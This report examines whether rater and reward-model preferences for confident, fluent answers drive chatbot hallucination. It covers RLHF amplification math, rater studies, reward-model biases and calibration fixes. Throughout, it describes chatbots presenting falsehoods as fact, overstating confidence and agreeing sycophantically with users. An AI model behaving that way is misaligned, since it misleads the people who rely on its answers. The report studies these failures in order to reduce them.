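# Human raters and reward models favoring confident, fluent answers as a cause of chatbot hallucination

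## How human ratings become a training signal, and the four steps of the argument

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Researchers have proposed several explanations, one of which involves the human judgments that developers partly train chatbots on. Companies pay raters to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. If raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident, detailed and well organized to answers that admit doubt, training on their choices could make chatbots sound confident whether or not they are right.

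In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put a simple question to DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model. They asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and requested a date only if the model knew it. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong; the real one falls in autumn. Now imagine a rater who has to judge these answers:

- "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July."
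- "I'm not sure, but I think Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July."
- "I don't know Adam Kalai's birthday."

The middle answer opens with a hedge, wording that signals doubt. A phrase such as "I'm certain" would be a certainty marker. An answer with neither is a plain statement, like the top one. The last answer is an abstention.

A rater who looked up the date would probably rank the abstention first, since it is the only answer that contains no falsehood, and the hedged date second, because the hedge at least warns the reader. A rater with a minute per comparison and no time to check sees a direct answer, the same answer with a hedge, and no answer at all. The explanation assumes that this hurried rater picks the direct answer, and that enough raters do the same to shape the finished chatbot.

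### From rating to behavior

Training starts from a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) to produce the SFT model, which already replies to questions as a chatbot does. The SFT model then generates several answers to each of many prompts. Raters compare these answers, and their judgments of which are better make up the preference data. Developers use this data to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for quality.

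The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization method, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the chatbot on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

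OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. The raters' instructions covered truthfulness, but raters had to put helpfulness to the user first when the goals conflicted. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations, although the researchers said they really cared about these two qualities.

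A rater's preference doesn't show that an answer is true. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The two "3 July" answers both give the wrong date, but comparing them still produces a training example like any other.

RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. Lambert places it beside supervised fine-tuning and a newer form of reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. AI models now make some of the comparisons too. Outsiders do not know how much the latest chatbots rely on human judgments and how much on AI ones, though leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

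### How a small preference becomes a large one

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry rule, which converts scores into chances. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over the preference data, which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another approaches the share of raters who preferred it.

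The RLHF stage then maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is there to keep the chatbot from exploiting quirks of the reward model. The best possible solution has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

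$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores, so a small $\beta$ magnifies small gaps. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different chatbots.

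An idealized example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a chatbot has one answer to a question and two ways to word it, confident or hedged, and raters pick the confident wording 60% of the time. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.405. If the starting model uses both wordings equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident wording by $\exp(0.405/0.1)$, or $1.5^{10}$, which is about 58. The trained model then uses the confident wording about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

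Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for both RLHF and DPO. Training raises the raters' preference to the power $1/\beta$. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, an 80% preference becomes 99.9999%. With the settings of the illustration, weaker preferences also grow, from 55% to 88% and from 51% to 60%. Only at $\beta = 1$ would the chatbot hedge as often as the raters preferred hedging. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had hedged 99% of the time, the same training would have raised the share of confident wording to only 37%.

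These formulas assume idealized conditions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make a similar argument about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They list the idealizations as unlimited preference data and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum, neither of which real training has.

Their analysis also shows that a majority of raters preferring confident answers is not enough to make the average reward favor them. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the confident answer, so a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the confident answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% reject it in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The confident answers win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41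 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, slightly below zero. Under light training pressure, the chatbot would drift toward hedging.

The mathematics would amplify a preference for hedging just as it amplifies one for confidence, so a bias toward confidence has to come from the raters or from something else that gets into the reward model. If raters picked the hedged wording 60% of the time, the chatbot in the illustration would end up hedging 98% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues in fact list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

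Raters' ability to detect errors matters as much as their taste in wording, because a single score reflects both. The illustration can be extended by adding the two effects together. If raters choose a true answer over an equally worded false one only 55% of the time, truth adds 0.20 to the reward and confident wording adds 0.41. A confident falsehood then scores higher than a hedged truth, though a confident truth would score higher than either. A chatbot that was equally likely to give the confident falsehood or the hedged truth before training would end up giving the falsehood about 89% of the time. If raters chose the true answer 70% of the time, truth would add 0.85, and the hedged truth would score well above the confident falsehood.

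### Three faults and two measures

Writing on hallucination often conflates false statements, overconfidence and failures to abstain. A wrong birthday, such as "3 July", is a false statement with or without a hedge. A chatbot is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. If it guesses birthdays and calls every guess certain, it is overconfident even about the few it gets right. It fails to abstain when it gives an answer but should have said "I don't know". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three by recording hedges separately and by reporting both coverage, the share of questions a chatbot answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

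Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so that a suitably hedged mistake would not count. This report uses the word similarly, to mean a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. By this definition, a chatbot can hallucinate more after training without making any new errors, if it drops the hedges from its old ones. To show that training produces more falsehoods, researchers therefore have to count false statements whether or not the chatbot hedges them.

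Researchers also disagree about which answers count as confident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts every answer that expresses no uncertainty, including plain statements. Sadi and colleagues put plain statements in a middle category, between hedged and assertive answers. The same set of answers can therefore look very confident under the first scheme and moderately confident under the second.

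Not every confident error involves uncertainty, either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess and that a model may instead be repeating a common human misconception. In that case, there may have been no hedge for raters to discourage.

Many experiments avoid the problem of wording by asking the chatbot to state its confidence as a number. This stated confidence is different from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output. Two measures compare confidence with accuracy. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. A perfect ECE is 0. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than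 a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Take ten answers, of which five are correct. The chatbot states 90% confidence for five of the ten, and three of those are right. It states 60% for the other five, and two of those are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.25. There are 25 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them and ties in 12, which gives an AUC of (9 + 6)/25, or 0.6. Other statements of confidence about the same ten answers give very different results:

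| Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers (three correct), 60% for five (two correct) | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 90% for all ten | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% for the five correct, 90% for the five wrong | 0.45 | 1 |

A chatbot that puts 50% confidence on every answer has a perfect ECE but doesn't help its user tell correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues make this point with a similar example. The last row shows the reverse case, a chatbot that is badly overconfident about its errors but always gives them lower confidence than its correct answers. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an underconfident chatbot scores badly too.

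Every row has five false statements, but abstaining would change that number. If the chatbot declined the five questions on which it was 60% confident, it would make two false statements instead of five, but it would also give two fewer correct answers. Training that pushed it to answer those questions again would add three false statements and raise selective risk from 40% to 50%.

### The argument step by step

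Some papers treat the whole explanation as settled. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls it "widely recognized" that reward models often score polished, confident answers higher even when they are wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) links a reward for verbosity and confidence to a chatbot's "detailed fabrications" in a single sentence. That sentence combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

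1. Raters prefer confident, detailed, well-formatted answers to hedged ones or to "I don't know". This is wrong if raters who compare answers of equal correctness choose the hedged or plainer version at least as often.
2. Reward models learn the preference. This is wrong if reward models trained on the raters' choices score confident and hedged versions of an answer alike. It also fails as a claim about raters if the reward model's bias has no counterpart in the preference data, since developers usually build the reward model from the SFT model and it may inherit the bias from there.
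3. Training on the reward makes chatbots overconfident. The test is to compare an SFT model with the same model after RLHF. The claim is wrong if confidence rises no faster than accuracy, or if the gap grows just as much under a reward that does not favor confidence.
4. The overconfidence yields more false statements. This is wrong if the trained chatbot makes no more false statements than the SFT model on the same questions, however firmly it words them.

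*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the central experiments on steps 2 and 3, and traces overconfidence after RLHF to reward models that favor high stated confidence.

Step 4 needs a separate mechanism, because a chatbot can change its tone without changing what it asserts. Most likely, the chatbot guesses where it would otherwise have declined to answer, as in the ten-answer example. It might also give a precise date where a vaguer answer would have been true; Kalai and colleagues contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". And if raters like detail, answers will be longer and contain more claims, any of which could be false.

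## What human raters prefer and which errors they miss

Raters may favor confident falsehoods because they dislike answers that express doubt or because they miss the errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for both problems in crowdworkers' ratings.

### Errors that raters miss

One experiment covered 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four chatbots and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. An answer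 of "I don't know" would probably count as a refusal, although these tasks rarely called for one.

The regression counted only the errors that crowdworkers had flagged, so the small effect of factual errors doesn't prove that raters are indifferent to truth. A second experiment tested how many errors they missed. The researchers generated 1,500 new texts and varied the style with instructions that raters could not see. They told the chatbot to sound cautious and uncertain in some texts, like someone unfamiliar with the topic, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers again checked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

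| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers judged the assertive texts the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the reverse. The researchers found errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did in the assertive texts, but less than twice as often in the cautious ones.

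The raters all had perfect approval records on earlier tasks, and the researchers instructed them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts, and the median pay was above £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Their overall impression of a text also seems to have affected how they judged its facts. When the researchers included texts written for a different prompt, crowdworkers marked them as less factual, even though the mismatch had no bearing on whether the facts were true.

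The researchers call their own checks "expert" annotations but concede that these are not strictly unbiased. If the checked texts were split evenly across the five versions of the prompt, each version had only about 60, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% may come from fewer than ten texts. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on the assertive texts is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

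A third group of crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may simply come across as assertive. The two ratings also overlap in meaning, because a persuasive text is already close to a good one. The instruction to be cautious changed the content of the chatbots' answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one chatbot replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. A rater could mark this answer down without being prejudiced against hedging.

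Length and detail also impress people. The crowdworkers preferred longer texts until repetition set in. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators took dense text and numerous references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants used only a chatbot's explanation to estimate the chance that its answer was right. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants judged correctness rather than choosing between two answers, so the result suggests why people might prefer detailed answers but doesn't show how often they do.

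### Doubt and certainty in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched preference data for hedges and certainty markers. The data came from four datasets, three of human choices and one synthetic, used to train an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The researchers also measured how the reward model scored each kind of wording and how often people relied on answers that used it.

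| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | – | 4.03 | 86% |
| Certainty marker | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 | 10% |

Hedges and certainty markers were both more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with certainty markers and 9% more often than hedged text. They also preferred text with certainty markers to hedged text, by 8%. Raters therefore penalized hedging but did not reward certainty markers. The effects are small. If the 9% is a gap in percentage points, raters chose plain text over hedged text about 54.5% of the time, close to the 55% preference that the idealized training described earlier turns into 88%.

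However, a chatbot can sound sure without saying that it is. The last column comes from an experiment in which 25 people in the United States saw questions about obscure capital cities and the first words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly as often as on those with certainty markers, so deleting "I'm not sure, but" changed their behavior almost as much as replacing it with "I'm certain". Participants never saw the answers and were unlikely to know the capitals, so they had little besides the wording to go on. Wording probably matters less in ordinary use.

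The reward model's scores show a far stronger preference than the data does. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap of 5.9 between plain statements and hedges means a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain statement. But the researchers again scored only the opening words of replies. The reward model learned from full texts, so its exact scores for these fragments may not carry over to complete answers.

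Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. They tested a base model, an SFT model and an RLHF model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, along with Llama 2 base models and their chat versions. The base and SFT models produced more hedges than certainty markers, while the RLHF models did the opposite. This fits the preference data, because raters preferred certainty markers to hedges, and most of the prompts discouraged plain statements by asking the model to express how certain it was. Without such a request, nine chatbots used a marker of either kind in only 5% of their answers.

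When the researchers asked for markers, six of the nine chatbots used significantly more certainty markers than hedges, but the smallest Llama 2 model and Anthropic's Claude Instant hedged more. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, an RLHF model, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many ways besides RLHF. All of these results are for chatbots from 2023, which are several generations behind current ones.

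### Newer data, with length held constant

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analyzed seven preference datasets with a method that identifies what raters prefer without researchers having to guess in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, reduces the differences between two answers to a few recurring features, and a language model describes each feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

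Raters penalized doubt in some datasets but not in others. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 percentage points lower. On Reddit, where users' votes on comments served as the ratings, definitive and unqualified answers gained 8 points. In Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances had no significant effect. In PRISM, whose creators encouraged participants to discuss contentious topics, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points, and answers that declined to give any opinion lost 14.

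Formatting had a larger effect. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type added 19 points. Among the features the researchers highlight from that dataset, only refusals had a larger effect, subtracting 31 points. Community Alignment's raters also preferred bullet points to paragraphs by a wide margin, though the researchers estimate that 18% of the raters tended to prefer paragraphs. These data give stronger evidence that raters reward good formatting than that they reward confidence.

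The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF is weaker evidence about hedging than it looks, because the feature combines doubt with evasion. "I'm not sure, but I think it's 3 July" is grouped with answers that dodge the question. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, leaving mostly advice and opinion. Raters might treat doubt about a date differently from doubt about a career choice.

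Their features also describe correlations, which can mislead. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hedges may sometimes lose for the same reason. A clean test would give raters two versions of the same answer that differed only in the hedge. Neither this analysis nor the marker counts by Zhou and colleagues included that comparison.

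### When disliking a hedge is reasonable

If a chatbot hedges every answer, its hedges carry no information, and a rater has good reason to prefer the shorter version without them. When hedges are informative, a rater who doesn't know the subject can still have good reason to pick the more confident answer. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with certainty markers were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. But in training, a chatbot can win the same preference just by dropping the hedge.

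Psychologists have found that people dislike some expressions of doubt but not others. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of advisors who gave a range, gave a probability or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. However, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, notes that participants disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably".

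In nearly all of Gaertig and Simmons's (2023) studies, people were more likely to choose an advisor's numerical forecast over their own if it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always significant. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones.

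This evidence suggests that people least like hedges such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's 3 July", and should prefer a range such as "sometime in autumn". But these advisors were forecasting events that nobody could be certain about. A birthday is a recorded fact, so people may take a chatbot's doubt about it as a sign of incompetence.

Hedges can also help people catch errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants read exchanges about a puzzle and judged whether the latest move was right. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the message about the move was generic, but only 36.4% when it was hedged. When messages were hedged only if the model's measured uncertainty passed a threshold, participants accepted 50.2% of wrong moves, and their ability to tell right moves from wrong ones did not improve in the same way. Steyvers and colleagues, however,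 made participants better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones by matching the wording of explanations to the models' internal confidence.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), described in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the chatbot's answer and their willingness to act on it. Abstaining from some questions doesn't seem to make users trust a chatbot's other answers more, either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived hallucinations as more confident than refusals, but they did not perceive definitive answers as more confident when the system sometimes refused.

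People can learn whether hedges are reliable if they find out which answers were right. Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round version of the capitals game in which participants saw the full answers and got feedback after each decision. When the markers were accurate, participants soon relied on nearly every answer with a certainty marker and almost no hedged ones, and they made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, five confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong, and participants then averaged only 86% on the rounds in which the markers were accurate. Raters who compare answers for training data usually get no such feedback, so they have little chance to learn whether a chatbot's hedges are reliable.

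Raters' choices are not always firm, either. The annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Instructions can also shift judgments. When Hosking and colleagues had raters look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked those errors more closely.

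## What reward models learn, and what training on them does to confidence

Raters dislike hedges only mildly, but the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored hedged openings far below plain ones. If reward models generally amplify raters' preferences, a weak preference could be enough to make a chatbot overconfident.

### Structure, vagueness and length

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the preferences of reward models and people for five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

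The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. Across the five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for random choices. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

People liked the structured versions about as often as the models did, so the most striking of these numbers is not an exaggeration of human preference. The two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. The jargon result fits the idea that reward models magnify a slight preference in their training data. In a sample of that data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, and the trained models favored jargon much more than people did.

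The vague versions replaced a few specific claims with many broad ones, which are harder to get wrong. A chatbot trained to favor such answers would say "sometime in autumn" instead of "3 July", and would probably make fewer false statements. But a vague answer can still sound certain, as "Exercise supports health" does. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague claims less because such claims are harder to falsify.

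Not all reward models favor long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older model from the OpenAssistant project picked the right answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. The four newer models did worse when the right answer was padded. Accuracy for the one from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

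Chatbots pick up these biases in training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, used GRPO to train two small chatbots on a reward model that favored wordy answers. One of them, Qwen3-4B, went from an average of 274 words per answer to 331. When the researchers first edited the reward model to weaken its dependence on surface features, the average was 285 words, and an AI judge rated the answers slightly better. The method could also edit the reward model's dependence on confidence and hedging, but the evaluation covered only quality, verbosity and sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots became more or less confident.

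### What a hedge costs a correct answer

Fein and colleagues also ran a controlled test, which the human data lacked. They began one version of each answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other with "The answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

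All five models generally preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The only exception in 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI's model on one set of trivia questions. Hedging the correct answer also made the models pick it over a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the model preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. The drop in accuracy from hedging was 9.4 points for the old OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones, but the old model had less accuracy to lose because it was often close to guessing.

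The researchers' repair relies on the fact that a reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activations $h$, before computing a score. They average the activations for many hedged answers, subtract the average for the direct versions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for hedging. They then remove that direction from the activations of every new answer:

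$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$, so the repair changes the score by $-(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Suppose $w \cdot p$ is −1.5, and $p \cdot h$ is 4 for a hedged answer and −1 for a direct one. Before the repair, this term lowers the hedged answer's score by 6 points and raises the direct one's by 1.5. The repair removes both effects and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

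Removing the direction nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging a correct answer, while accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time where it did not. After the removal, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The model's activations contained information about whether it could identify the correct answer, but the penalty for hedging had masked it.

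Removing a direction can also destroy information. In another test, the researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the models favored higher confidence on questions they got right. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, so that model's preference for confidence had been partly justified. The method also failed on sycophancy, because no single direction separated unhelpful agreement from helpful agreement.

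### Confidence scores on good and bad answers

Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence scores instead of hedges. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is labeled as better. To each answer they added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low, and they included an instruction explaining the scale. They then made four comparisons: the original pair without scores; the better answer with a low score against the worse answer with a high score; the better answer with a high score against the same answer with a low score; and the worse answer with a high score against the same answer with a low score.

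The table converts their counts to percentages. ArmoRM is a conventional reward model. Tulu 2 DPO is a chatbot trained with DPO. It can serve as a reward model because each answer's score can be calculated from how much training changed the probability the chatbot gives that answer. The last two columns show a Llama-3 reward model before and after one of the repairs described below.

| Choice | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, repaired |
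|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, no scores | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Worse answer with high score over better answer with low score | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |
| High score over low score, better answer | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High score over low score, worse answer | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |

Preferring a high confidence score on a good answer is reasonable, so the bottom row matters most. Both conventional reward models nearly always preferred a bad answer with high confidence to the same answer with low confidence. Adding a confidence score at the end was enough to make ArmoRM choose the worse answer in most pairs. The DPO model's preference for high confidence was much weaker, but almost as strong for bad answers as for good ones.

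These results support the claim that reward models favor confidence, but they are weaker evidence that the models learned this from raters. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so raters had few chances to reward a "9" or punish a "2". The models may have generalized from raters' dislike of hedges, or they may have inherited the bias from their initial training on ordinary text, where a high number beside a piece of writing often means it is good. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

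### Two ways to calibrate the reward

The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. It adds high and low confidence scores, $h$ and $l$, to the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ in ordinary preference data. The reward model $R$ then receives extra training to minimize the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\big).$$

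The first term falls when the model scores the chosen answer higher with high confidence than with low, and the second falls when it scores the rejected answer higher with low confidence than with high. A model that adds 3 points for high confidence everywhere has a loss of about 3.10. A model that ignores confidence has a loss of 1.39, the lowest possible for a model that treats both answers alike. To do better, a model has to tell good answers from bad ones. If it adds 3 points for high confidence on the chosen answer and subtracts 3 on the rejected one, its loss is 0.10.

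The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence statement from the chatbot's answer, scores what remains, and computes

$$r = r' + w\,(r' - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here $r'$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives 2.8 if the chatbot states 90% confidence but only 1.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 20%. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward when an answer scores above average and lowers it when the answer scores below average.

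The rule has two weaknesses. First, the reward for a given answer is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so it is always highest at 0% or 100%, and the chatbot has no incentive to state 70% when it is right 70% of the time. Second, the average mixes scores from different prompts, although reward models learn only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. An answer may therefore beat the average just because its question tends to draw high scores.

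Both repairs also treat the answer that the reward model or the raters prefer as the correct one, which avoids the need to check facts. But if raters missed the error in "3 July" and chose that answer over an abstention, PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence in that date. PPO-C rewards confidence in any falsehood that scores above average.

### What training did to stated confidence

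Leng and colleagues first compared existing chatbots before and after RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, SFT models gave a wider range of confidence scores, while models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones. They then trained two SFT models themselves, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Plain PPO used prompts that never asked for a confidence score. A variant asked for one in a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the uncorrected reward model. The results below are for Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA questions without written reasoning.

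| Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy | ECE + accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% | 93% |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 94% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected reward model | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 89% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 82% |

The last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy to ECE. This sum is exact if a chatbot is overconfident at every confidence level, because ECE then equals average confidence minus accuracy. If the chatbot is underconfident at some levels, its true average confidence is lower than the sum.

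The results in the paper's table don't consistently support its claim that plain PPO made calibration worse. For Llama3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell after plain PPO in 9 of 12 tests (six datasets, each with and without written reasoning). On CommonsenseQA, confidence seems to have risen by about one point and accuracy by almost five. For Mistral-7B without written reasoning, ECE rose in five of six tests, but always by less than 0.02. These results give little support to the third step of the argument, at least when confidence is measured as a stated number.

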